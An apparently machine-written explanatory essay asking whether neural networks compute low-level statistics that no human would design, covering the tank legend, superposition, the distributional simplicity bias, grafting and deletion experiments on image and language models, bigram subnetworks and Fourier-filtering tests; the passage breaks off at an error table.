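# Do neural networks compute low-level statistics that no human would design, and how can we tell?

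## What the question asks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the program does well on many examples of a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Engineers choose the task, the examples and the general layout, but training determines the calculations that the finished network performs between input and output, and engineers often cannot say what those calculations are. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to identify them, and may report that some part of a network responds to grass or tracks the length of a line of text. But a part that responds to photographs of grass might only be responding to their average greenness, and a part that handles numbers might use a method that no textbook teaches. Researchers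 disagree about how common such cases are, partly because the question combines several separate questions.

### The tank story

The usual illustration is a story about the US Army, which wanted a network that could spot camouflaged tanks among trees. The network sorted its photographs perfectly, including some held back from training, but did no better than chance on a new batch. Someone then noticed that all the tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny ones. The network had learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a version in 2011 in which the cause was a difference in how two rolls of film were developed, and the machine was "just measuring the total amount of light in the scene".

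This probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to 1992 and found that they contradict each other on almost everything, including the decade, the army, whether the camera was on a satellite or on the ground, whether the tanks were Soviet, American or plywood, and what the network detected instead of tanks (clouds, shadows, trees, brightness or film). Where a version has a citation, it leads to a fairly recent retelling, such as the one by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and no further. One person remembered hearing it in 1984 as a story about pigeons.

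The tank story most likely began with a question from the audience at a talk. In an email that appears in *Machine learning and unintended consequences* on the forum LessWrong, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles about training a "random net" to detect tanks. He stood up and suggested that the net had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anybody checked. Branwen thinks the talk concerned a Philco-Ford project that Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall described in 1964. Their system first passed the photographs through a Laplacian, an operation that responds to local changes in brightness and discards the overall level, so it probably could not have used overall brightness. The Army then classified the final reports, which may be why no rebuttal spread as widely as the rumour.

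Branwen also doubts that a modern image network would be fooled in this way. Engineers commonly rescale pixel values to a standard average before training. They brighten and darken the training images at random and use a million or more images from many different cameras. The design of convolutional networks, which slide small patterns of weights across the picture, also biases them towards detecting edges. These are good reasons, but they concern only one statistic, the average over the whole picture. Neither they nor the debunking of the anecdote shows whether networks use local colour, fine texture or the residue of image compression.

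### A four-pixel photograph

A greyscale photograph with two rows and two columns of pixels is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The top row is bright sky, with values 0.9 and 0.7, and the bottom row is dark ground, with values 0.3 and 0.1.

Suppose a layer with two units takes this image as input. Unit A multiplies every pixel by ¼ and adds the results to get 0.5, the mean brightness. Unit B subtracts the average of the bottom row from the average of the top row to get 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The pair (0.5, 0.6) is the layer's *internal vector*, or activation, for this image. Real layers do the same kind of arithmetic with hundreds or thousands of units, and there is a simple nonlinear step between layers, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

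A *direction* is a fixed pattern across those numbers, and a weighted sum measures its strength for any image. The direction (1, 0) gives the value of unit A. The direction (1, ½) gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, the brightness of the top row. It gives the top row's brightness for every other image too, although neither unit measures that by itself. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as overall brightness or brightness of the sky, that the network represents, often as a direction. A *circuit* is a set of connected components and weights that carries out one computation. If a later unit computes 1 − A and the program labels a high result "tank", then the four weights of ¼, unit A and the link to the output form the circuit of the legend.

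In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Two numbers can hold three features if the features' directions lie 120 degrees apart in the plane, but a feature present at strength 1 then produces a false reading of −½ along each of the other two. A later step that sets negative readings to zero removes these false readings, as long as the features rarely occur together. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes what looks like an example in the image classifier InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons that respond to several unrelated things can arise in other ways.

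*Low-order statistics* are the means of the input values (first order) and their variances and covariances (second order). The four pixels have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1. Covariances measure how pairs of pixels vary together across a collection of photographs, such as whether the top-left pixel tends to be bright when the top-right one is. Shuffling the picture so that its rows are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, 0.3 leaves the mean and variance unchanged, and Unit A still outputs 0.5. Unit B's output falls to zero because the shuffle removes the sky, leaving the two rows equally bright on average.

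Unit B computes the difference between two averages, which is a very low-level calculation. But anyone who looked through the landscape photographs that activate it most strongly would see one horizon after another, and would probably label it a horizon detector.

### Three questions in one

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use a philosophical distinction between the vehicle of a representation (the neuron or direction inside the network) and its content (what it stands for in the world). They criticize researchers for using "feature" to mean both, and ask what makes a given vector represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Olah and colleagues encountered the same problem in practice. They found that people in the field lacked clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly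 correlated with an object".

What a vector tracks is therefore one question. How the network computes it is another, and whether people can describe it is a third. A vector is *human-legible* if people can describe it accurately enough to predict how it will behave on new inputs. The answers turn up in many combinations:

- The network of the tank legend tracks a pixel statistic, computes it in the most obvious way possible, and takes one sentence to describe.
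- Modular addition is clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The sum is as familiar as a quantity can be, but a small network learned to find it with a Fourier transform, which breaks functions into waves. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.
- InceptionV1 contains units that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth, blurry content on the other. Olah and colleagues had not expected any such thing and were confused at first. They now think these high-low frequency detectors help find the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background, and they call them simple.
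- Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe work that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero. Nobody had names for them. Four grandmasters, all of them winners of world titles, nonetheless managed to learn them.
- In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked the mood of a text reasonably well. Hewitt and colleagues warn that the human word fits this machine quantity only in part, and that using it hides the places where the two come apart.

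Arguments go wrong when people treat evidence on one of these questions as evidence on another. Sharkey and colleagues write of the "potentially alien cognition" of networks, and cite image models that recognise elephants by their hide, models that recognise fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and the Fourier method for addition. The elephant models use texture where people would use shape. The fish models use fingers, which are ordinary objects but the wrong ones. Only the addition example involves a strange procedure, and it computes an ordinary sum.

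### "No human would design"

The phrase "no human would design" is also ambiguous. Engineers did choose to work with crude pixel statistics before deep learning, so the phrase is false if it means that no engineer would. They built image classifiers on Fourier filters and on colour histograms, which count how many pixels fall into each range of colour and ignore where they are. Kanal recalled that the Army gave the money promised to his tank project, which used a layered network, to a group working on coherent optical filtering instead. That is a low-level Fourier method, deliberately designed by people, that uses lenses to pick out spatial frequencies in a picture. The early layers of trained image networks also contain edge detectors that closely resemble, and sometimes exactly match, ones that engineers had already written by hand.

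Classifiers that use hand-designed features can also rely on shortcuts. Branwen cites a 2019 comparison between a convolutional network and an older classifier built on hand-designed image descriptors. The older classifier recognised horses by the copyright watermark on the photographs, while the network used the horse itself, though it may have used blue sky to recognise aeroplanes.

The phrase might instead mean that no engineer would want the computation because it is wrong for the job, as with finding tanks by the weather. That is a complaint about the training data, and the computation may be trivial to understand. Or it might mean that people would not choose the method, even if they understand it. They know the mathematics behind the Fourier method for sums well, for example, but would not use it to add two small numbers. The strongest reading is that people could not understand the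 computation even if it were laid out in front of them. The AlphaZero concepts come closer to that than any average over pixels does, but they are about strategy, which is far above the level of the input. Whether a computation is low-level therefore doesn't determine whether it is alien to people.

### Where researchers stand

Olah and colleagues are optimistic that people can understand what neural networks compute. They spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, and report that the network was surprisingly "approachable" when they had expected a mess. The typical neuron turns out to have a simple explanation, and the weights between neurons often form an algorithm that people can read, as with the units that detect curves. They admit exceptions, such as a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also suspect that similar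 features form in many different networks, but call their evidence anecdotal. This idea is related to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different learners settle on the same concepts.

Freiesleben (2023) is more sceptical. In his review, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, he criticises an argument that he thinks much of the field accepts. The argument is that because people use concepts to do certain tasks, and networks now do those tasks, networks must have developed the same concepts and must store them in particular units. He points out that a network can tell sweaters from shoes in several ways. It might use the shape that defines the object, or other cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It might also use a texture typical of sweaters, which is a reliable cue that people ignore, or background colours that happen to appear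 with sweaters in one collection of photographs.

Freiesleben thinks networks probably use all of these. Engineers routinely reuse a trained network for a new task with good results, which would not work if it had learned only the quirks of one dataset. This shows that the features are general, but not that they are human. For human concepts, he cites a method that finds the direction separating, say, pictures with red in them from pictures without, then checks whether a push along that direction changes the network's answer. By this test, red matters for recognising fire engines. But if the only orange things in the example pictures are basketballs, a "basketball" direction may really be an orange direction. The method also cannot find non-human concepts, because people have to supply the examples. His main evidence for non-human concepts is that noise too faint for people to see can make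 a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. He concludes that networks likely learn some human and some non-human concepts, and he speculates that the useful non-human ones are far more numerous, though nobody has counted them.

His example of networks that tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background needs correcting. As Branwen notes, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would spot the flaw.

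Freiesleben is harshest on the idea that single units stand for human concepts. One well-known study compared the region where a unit was active with the region where people had marked a concept. The best examples overlapped by about 30 per cent, and anything above 4 per cent counted as a match. When researchers later removed units, performance on the affected class fell by only about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. These results are a problem for anyone who interprets a network neuron by neuron. They are less of a problem for Olah's group, whose claim is about directions in general and who, for the curve detectors, also read the weights and wrote a working replacement by hand.

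The two sides also differ over what a concept is. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it effectively. On that definition, the high-low frequency detectors became a human concept around the time Olah's group explained them, and any non-human concept will become human once somebody works it out. Barez and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2026 survey by defining a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts and "need not admit a natural human description". Overall brightness qualifies, and so does a pattern that nobody will ever name. However, they use "feature" for representations of concepts that people can interpret, and say that representations of other concepts remain underexplored. If most researchers look for concepts they can name, it is hard to infer much from how rarely they report others. AI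 Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* lists the matter as an open question, which still seems right.

### What would count as evidence

Testing whether a vector in a tank detector computes mean brightness requires images in which brightness and the presence of a tank vary independently. If all the tanks are in dark photographs, a vector that is high for bright photographs and low for dark ones could be tracking either brightness or the absence of tanks. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of the four-pixel image raises unit A by exactly 0.1 and leaves unit B unchanged. Scrambling the pixels also leaves unit A unchanged. A vector that responds to both changes as unit A does, on many images, is a good candidate for an average. If its value falls sharply when the pixels are rearranged, or jumps when someone pastes in a tank while holding the mean constant, it is computing something other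 than the mean, or something in addition to it.

A network's weights can help show whether it computes a low-level statistic. Equal weights on every pixel make an average, for example, which we can recognize without an experiment. In the simplest case, a brightness detector's filters would therefore look flat, not like the random noise that Branwen suggests would reveal it. But a deep network could spread the averaging over several layers so that no single filter shows it.

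A vector may carry information about brightness that no later layer uses, so Freiesleben also requires that removing or changing the part that carries the information should change the prediction. Researchers test this by ablation, which removes part of an internal vector, or by activation patching, which swaps in the value from another input. If patching in the value from a dark photograph makes the network answer "tank" for a photograph of a bright, empty field, the network relies on that value.

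The most common evidence, a label that somebody wrote after looking at the inputs with the highest readings, is also the weakest. Sharkey and colleagues report that this method yields plausible stories even for arbitrarily chosen directions, and that people gave the same directions in the language model BERT very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Labels from probes and sparse autoencoders, two tools for finding directions, also need checking. A label such as "grass" is therefore poor evidence that a direction doesn't compute a low-level statistic. Since the AlphaZero concepts had no names either, the lack of a label isn't evidence of a low-level statistic.

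In 2017 Henderson and Rothe tried a simple version of such a test on the image network VGG-16, with the tank story in mind. The network still classified a photograph of a tank well when they covered the sky, but did worse when they covered the treads. This is evidence that it wasn't relying on the weather. But treads are also a dense, repetitive texture, so covering them removes both part of the tank and a distinctive set of local pixel statistics.

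## Pixel averages and correlations in theory and in edited images

Early in training, an image classifier separates its classes mostly by their average pixel values, then by how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later by patterns that involve more pixels at once, such as edges. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) conjectured that this order holds for any classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting the weights slightly after each small batch of examples. They named it the *distributional simplicity bias*. The evidence for it is fairly good, but nearly all of it concerns early training, and people can easily misread the conjecture as a claim about finished networks.

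The statistics discussed here describe a collection of images. Unit A in the four-pixel example computed a single number, the average brightness of one photograph. The mean of a class is a picture in which each pixel is the average of the pixels at that position in every photograph in the class. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, birds and ships typically have blue backgrounds, so their mean pictures should be bluish. A network can learn to favour "ship" when the corners are blue without containing anything like unit A.

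### Why averages should come first

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, give a mathematical reason to expect this order. Training tries to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. A Taylor expansion rewrites a smooth function as its value at one point plus a series of corrections for moving away from that point. Belrose and colleagues expand the loss L around the mean input μ and then average over the data:

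E[L(x)] = L(μ) + ½ Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) + ⅙ Σᵢⱼₖ Lᵢⱼₖ E[(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ)(xₖ − μₖ)] + …

Here E means an average over the data, and Lᵢⱼ is a second derivative, which measures how the loss's slope with respect to pixel i changes as pixel j changes. Lᵢⱼₖ is the third derivative with respect to pixels i, j and k. The second term contains the covariances, the third contains averages of products of three deviations, and later terms contain products of four or more. No term contains the average deviation of a single pixel, because deviations from a mean average to zero. The mean still matters because the loss and all its derivatives are evaluated there.

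At the start of training, the later terms should be tiny. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so products of more deviations tend to be smaller, and the term of order n is also divided by n! (2, then 6, then 24). Take a pixel that varies around its mean in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its second-order term is a derivative multiplied by 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005, and its fourth-order term is another derivative multiplied by 0.0003 ÷ 24 = 0.0000125. If the two derivatives are about the same size, the second-order term is about 400 times larger.

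There are also far more combinations of four pixels than of two, which makes the later terms larger. Belrose and colleagues expect this to roughly cancel out the shrinking products if the pixels are independent, so that the relative size of the terms depends mainly on the factorial. This step is loose, because pixels in photographs are far from independent. During training, the derivatives become correlated with the corresponding statistics of the data, which makes the later terms grow. Belrose and colleagues suppose that these terms grow roughly in order, partly because SGD can at first reduce the loss most through the terms that account for most of it.

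The argument assumes that the loss equals its Taylor series over a wide enough region around the mean. Networks that use ReLU, the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, violate this assumption, although smooth functions can approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely. The data must also have finite moments of every order, which pixels do because their values are bounded, and the higher derivatives must be reasonably well behaved at the start. Even under these assumptions, the expansion makes the order plausible but doesn't prove it.

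### A single neuron, worked out in full

Refinetti and colleagues did derive the order mathematically, but for a network with only one neuron. Their inputs come in two classes. The first two numbers of each input fall somewhere inside one of two rectangles, depending on the class, and all the other numbers are noise. The neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an S-shaped curve. Refinetti and colleagues expand the equation for how the weights change during training and look at what each successive term contributes:

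1. With only the first term, the weights come to point along the difference between the two class means, m = μ₊ − μ₋. The neuron asks which average the input looks more like.
2. With the next term, they point along C⁻¹m, where C is the covariance within the classes. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical statistical method that discounts directions in which members of the same class differ a lot.
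3. The term after that adds no statistical information. The following one brings in fourth-order statistics that the mean and covariance don't account for, and these turn the weights towards the best possible answer.

The second stage can change which pixel gets the most weight, as a two-pixel example shows. Suppose class A has the mean (0.2, 0.4) and class B has the mean (0.6, 0.5), so that m = (0.4, 0.1) and the first pixel looks four times as useful. Within each class, the first pixel has a variance of 0.04, the second has a variance of 0.0025, and the two are uncorrelated. Dividing each entry of m by its variance gives (10, 40), so the second pixel gets four times the weight of the first because its small difference is much more reliable.

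When Refinetti and colleagues simulated the neuron, its weights lined up with the difference of means early on, then moved towards Fisher's discriminant and beyond it. The neuron separated the classes with a straight line throughout, so its computation never became more complicated, although the statistics that shaped its weights did. It isn't an example of a procedure that no human would design, since it spends the middle of its training approximating a textbook method.

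### Training on imitation photographs

This analysis doesn't extend even to networks with two layers, so Refinetti and colleagues studied larger networks experimentally. They made imitations of CIFAR-10, called clones. For the crudest useful clone, they drew the images in each class from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the mean and covariance of the real class and no other structure. Two better clones came from image generators and captured more of the higher-order statistics. The researchers trained the same network, ResNet18, from the same starting weights on each clone and on the real photographs, and measured its accuracy on real photographs throughout training.

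For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on Gaussian blurs did as well as the one trained on photographs. The networks trained on the two better clones matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The pattern also appeared in older and newer convolutional networks and in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It doesn't depend on starting from random weights, because it also appeared in a ResNet18 that had already learned to classify ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. One small network without convolutions did better in the long run when trained on the Gaussian clone than on the weaker generator's pictures, perhaps because exact means and covariances were more useful to it than imprecise higher-order structure.

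Matching curves are indirect evidence that the network trained on photographs used only means and covariances, because two networks can have equal accuracy and still make different mistakes. The experiments also covered only CIFAR-10, because ImageNet would have needed a separate generator for each of its thousand classes.

### Grafting and deleting statistics

Belrose and colleagues reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. They proposed two criteria for saying that a network "uses" statistics up to order k. First, grafting those statistics from class B onto images of class A should make the network treat the images as members of B, which would show that the statistics affect its answer. Second, deleting all the statistics above order k should not make the network perform worse, which would show that it doesn't need them.

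The simplest graft shifts the mean. In the two-pixel example, B's mean minus A's mean is (0.4, 0.1), so adding this difference to the A image (0.3, 0.3) gives (0.7, 0.4). A classifier that picks the nearest class mean puts the original image in A, since it lies 0.14 from A's mean and 0.36 from B's. It puts the shifted image in B, since that lies 0.50 from A's mean and 0.14 from B's. In a real photograph, such a shift would mostly add a faint, blurry tint, and the object's outlines would remain visible, so a classifier that relied on outlines should still choose A.

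Adding a constant can push pixels above 1 or below 0. Belrose and colleagues used one method that shifts the mean while staying within bounds, and another called *quantile normalisation*. For each pixel position and colour, the second method goes as follows:

1. Find where the pixel's value ranks among the values at that position in the source class, say at the 80th percentile.
2. Look up the value at the 80th percentile for the same position in the target class.
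3. Replace the old value with the new one.

This matches the whole range of values at each position, including the mean, and leaves the relations between pixels largely intact. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a Pekinese, with goldfish as the target, the grass became slightly darker and the fur reddish, but the picture still obviously showed a dog.

To graft covariances as well, they used *Gaussian optimal transport*. It subtracts the source mean from the image, multiplies what is left by a matrix, and adds the target mean:

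T(x) = M(x − μ_P) + μ_Q, with M = P^(−½) (P^(½) Q P^(½))^(½) P^(−½)

P and Q are the covariance matrices of the source and target classes. If pixels are uncorrelated, M multiplies each deviation by the target's standard deviation and divides it by the source's. Suppose the two pixels both have a standard deviation of 0.1 in class A, and have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.05 in class B. The image (0.3, 0.3) deviates from A's mean by (0.1, −0.1). M rescales this to (0.2, −0.05), and adding B's mean gives (0.8, 0.45). When pixels are correlated, M also mixes them. Of all the ways to give the source images the target's mean and covariance, this method moves them the least in average squared distance.

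For the deletion test, they needed images with the right low-order statistics and as little other structure as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is, so they used *maximum-entropy sampling*. To keep only first-order information, they drew each pixel independently from the values seen at its position in the class. To keep the mean and covariance, they drew images from a Gaussian, which has the highest entropy of any distribution with that mean and covariance. Gaussian samples can fall outside the permitted range of pixel values, so they also used optimisation to adjust a batch of images until its statistics matched the class, while keeping the values in range and the entropy as high as possible. This produces readable handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 it produces smears that look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs.

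### What the networks did with the edited images

Belrose and colleagues trained several modern image classifiers for 65,536 steps each and tested them throughout. On CIFAR-10, random guessing would put 10 per cent of the edited images in the target class, and a network that ignored the edits should put far fewer there, since it would keep choosing the original class. On quantile-normalised images, the networks tended to choose the target class between about step 16 and step 4,096, with a peak near step 512. When the edits included covariances, ConvNeXt chose the target class for over 40 per cent of images at its peak near step 1,024, less than a sixtieth of the way through training.

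The deletion test gave similar results. Accuracy on images with only first-order information peaked early in training, and accuracy on images that also had the right covariances peaked later and higher. On some datasets, certain networks early in training classified the images with independently drawn pixels more accurately than they classified real photographs, even though a colour image made this way looks mostly like speckle to a person.

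The effect then disappeared, and by the end of training, accuracy on the altered images had often fallen below 10 per cent. The grafted statistics therefore rarely overrode the rest of the picture in a finished network. If anything, this is evidence against the claim that finished networks classify by pixel means, but it doesn't show that they ignore pixel means. A graft sets the low-order statistics against everything else in the image, and a cue too weak to prevail there can still decide how a network classifies blurred or ambiguous photographs.

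The pattern also depends on the images. The drop was modest for handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, probably because means and covariances are enough to produce realistic examples. With photographs of house numbers, no network beat chance on the first-order images. Belrose and colleagues think the colours, fonts and backgrounds vary so much that the average picture contains little information about the digit. Network size made very little difference.

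Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, separate the statistics in another way, by splitting images into waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). When a kind of image has the same statistics everywhere in the frame, as textures roughly do, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. They trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, and also tested it on patches with phases swapped between the classes. Early in training, the swap made little difference, so the network must have been using amplitudes. Later, it did worse on the swapped patches.

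People rely heavily on phases. Ricci and colleagues combined the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph, and the result looks like a noisy bird. Early in training, the network was using the amplitudes, which matter less to human vision. Its cue is still easy to understand, since a correlation between two pixels is a simple idea. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the covariance matrix of a single class has about 4.7 million distinct entries, and no one could describe them all except by giving the formula.

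Covariances may also help a network learn information carried by phases. Ricci and colleagues proved that when an image has N uncorrelated, equally variable pixels, a single neuron needs more than roughly N³ examples to pick up information carried only by phases. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, N³ is about 17 million, though the theorem concerns only how the number of examples grows with N. In natural images, slow, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones, and this imbalance greatly speeds up the learning of phases even when the amplitudes don't help to tell the classes apart.

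### Word frequencies as moments

Belrose and colleagues show that text has a close equivalent of pixel averages and correlations. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An *n-gram* is a combination of n tokens, so a unigram statistic is how often one token occurs and a bigram statistic is how often a pair does.

Suppose the only tokens are "apple", written as (1, 0), and "pear", written as (0, 1). The text "apple apple pear" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1). The second number in such a list is 1 if the first word is "pear", and the fifth is 1 if the third word is "apple", so their product is 1 only when both are true. The average of this product over many texts is the probability that a text has "pear" in first place and "apple" in third. That average is a second-order moment and also the frequency of a pair of tokens. The same reasoning works for any number of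 tokens, so every moment of text encoded this way is an n-gram frequency.

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of learned numbers. Because this step is linear, two collections of text with the same n-gram frequencies up to order k also have embeddings with the same moments up to order k. The frequencies of single tokens therefore correspond to the mean image in a set of photographs. The paper's definition of an n-gram includes tokens with gaps between them, but for practical reasons its experiments tested only unbroken sequences.

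Belrose and colleagues ran the deletion test on Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. The models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI saved copies of them at many points in training. The researchers generated some nonsense text by drawing each token according to its overall frequency, and some in which each token depended only on the one before. The models became good at predicting the first kind, then the second. Their loss on such text reached its lowest point between about steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,024, much as with images.

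After that the loss fell again, which had not happened with images. The likely reason is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the text the model is currently processing. Early in training, the 12-billion-parameter model predicted the end of a nonsense passage no better than the beginning, but late in training its predictions improved as the passage went on. So the model did well on text without higher-order structure at both stages, probably because it had little besides token frequencies to go on at first and could later work out the unusual statistics of the passage. This is a weakness of the deletion test, because a network can pass it by learning in context.

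Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, tested relations between tokens that need not be next to each other. They built clones of a collection of Wikipedia articles, limiting how many tokens could interact at once in each clone. They set the limit through the number of layers in a simplified transformer, where one layer captures pairs and two capture triples. They trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in the real articles and tested it on the clones. For about 20 passes through the data, it did about equally well on all of them. Its performance levelled off after about 60 passes on the clones with the lowest limits, but kept improving on those with higher limits.

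Language models seem to retain more of their early behaviour than image classifiers do. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied over 1,400 saved copies of models with three architectures. In all of them, predictions first resembled single-word frequencies, then two-word frequencies, and so on up to five-word frequencies. At the peak, a formula using word frequency, five-word frequency and similarity of meaning to the context accounted for 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. It still accounted for at least half at the end of training, even in the largest models.

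A perfect predictor of English would also agree with word counts much of the time, because the counts come from English, so that last figure is weak evidence that language models are mostly frequency tables. A more informative result from Michaelov and colleagues is that the models still gave common words more probability than the five-word counts justified. Even this is hard to interpret, because most five-word sequences are too rare for their counts to be reliable, so a good predictor would also use simpler frequencies. Individual neurons that respond to frequency are better evidence that it plays a role inside finished models, and they are described later with the language-model circuits.

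### Image generators, and what the order of learning means

The same order appears in diffusion models, which are not trained to classify images. They generate images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, and they learn to do this by predicting the noise added to real images. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained one on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They also tested it on samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as those images but no other structure. For about the first thousand training steps, the model removed noise from the Gaussian samples as well as it did from photographs. After that, it started to do better on photographs. The result was the same with portraits of celebrities.

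Bardone and colleagues proved a version of this for a denoiser with a single neuron. If the data have d dimensions, the neuron can find a pattern in the covariances with slightly more than d examples, but it needs at least about d³ to find an independent pattern in the fourth-order statistics. When the two patterns tend to occur together, it can find both with only slightly more than d examples. The simple statistics help the neuron find the complicated ones, which agrees with what Ricci and colleagues found for phases. This may be why real networks learn non-Gaussian statistics so much sooner than the d³ figure suggests.

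It is less clear that networks prefer low-order statistics as such. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that networks might instead be biased towards whatever patterns occur disproportionately often in the training data. Those patterns might happen to be low-order because of nature or the way people collect data. Training networks on data in which a common pattern is complicated and a rare one is simple would help to separate these explanations. Barez and colleagues note that researchers seldom manipulate training data at realistic scales because it costs too much.

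If networks end up using statistics that people can't make sense of, these are probably high-order. The philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that good image classification depends on correlations among three or more pixels. They say these correlations might be so complex and gerrymandered that they have "no direct translation" into human categories, but they treat this as an open empirical question. Evidence that networks rely on means and covariances early in training can't settle it, because that is when the statistics are easiest to describe.

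### Finding the statistics inside the network

None of the grafting, deletion or clone experiments identifies an internal vector that carries a low-order statistic. They change the input or the training data and measure the answers, the loss or the predictions. If a graft makes the network label a dog "goldfish" at step 1,024, the cause could be one direction that measures redness or a small bias spread over thousands of weights. The tests also don't show what later happens to whatever the network was using early in training. It might disappear, remain as a minor influence, or become part of something more complicated.

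In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) froze the weights of trained language models and searched for a small subset that could make bigram predictions with nearly all the other weights set to zero. A bigram prediction depends only on the current token, so "York" might get a high probability after "New". In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, 0.17 per cent of the weights outside the embeddings were enough. This subset's losses on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.959 with those of a real bigram table. The largest share of these weights was in the first layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately.

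Such subnetworks persisted long after the full models had moved away from bigrams. In the billion-parameter model, the subnetwork matched bigrams best at about step 4,000, over 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had most resembled them. Later in training, an equally good match required more weights. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model had partly reused the weights for subtler predictions.

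However, a search over a billion weights can find subnetworks that match many different patterns, and this one also found bigram subnetworks in models with random weights. These matched bigrams less well, though the match could be close if the researchers put in embeddings from a trained model. The stronger evidence is that removing the subnetworks from fully trained models badly damaged their predictions. This shows that the models need those weights, but not that they need them only for bigrams. Chang and Bergen also found that the first layer of the full models sharply rotates the internal vectors away from the current token and towards the next one, and that the subnetworks often reproduce this rotation on their own.

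## Tests that remove texture, shape or fine detail

Removing something from a trained network's input can show what the network relies on. If people can still recognise a frog in a photograph after its fine detail is removed, but the network can't, the network was probably using that detail. These tests work on any classifier because they need no access to its weights. They started a long dispute about whether image networks recognise objects by texture instead of shape.

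### Fourier filtering

A Fourier filter splits an image into waves, deletes some of them and adds the rest back together. The four-pixel photograph is the sum of a flat grey of 0.5, a wave that adds 0.3 to the top row and subtracts 0.3 from the bottom row, and a wave that adds 0.1 to the left column and subtracts 0.1 from the right. Deleting the left-right wave makes both top pixels 0.8 and both bottom pixels 0.2. Every pixel changes, but the picture still shows bright sky above dark ground, and units A and B still output 0.5 and 0.6. A network that had learned to detect a brighter left side would no longer have that difference to detect.

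In a larger image, slow waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves carry the fine detail. A low-pass filter blurs the picture by keeping only the slow waves, and a high-pass filter keeps only the fast ones.

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, used such filters to test whether convolutional networks (CNNs) rely on the statistics of their training images. A network usually does well on new test images, but those images come from the same source as the training images and share their statistics. A good score therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything about objects. Jo and Bengio made altered versions of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a collection of house numbers called SVHN, aiming to change the strengths of the waves while keeping the contents as easy for people to recognise. A network that had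 learned what a frog looks like should do about equally well on the original and altered versions.

Their low-pass filter kept about 37 per cent of the waves in CIFAR-10 images and about 6 per cent in the house numbers. A second filter deleted a random tenth of the waves, the same ones in every image. They trained networks on one version and tested them on all of them. A network with 200 layers made these errors on CIFAR-10:

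| Training images | Error on unfiltered images | Error on low-pass images | Error on randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

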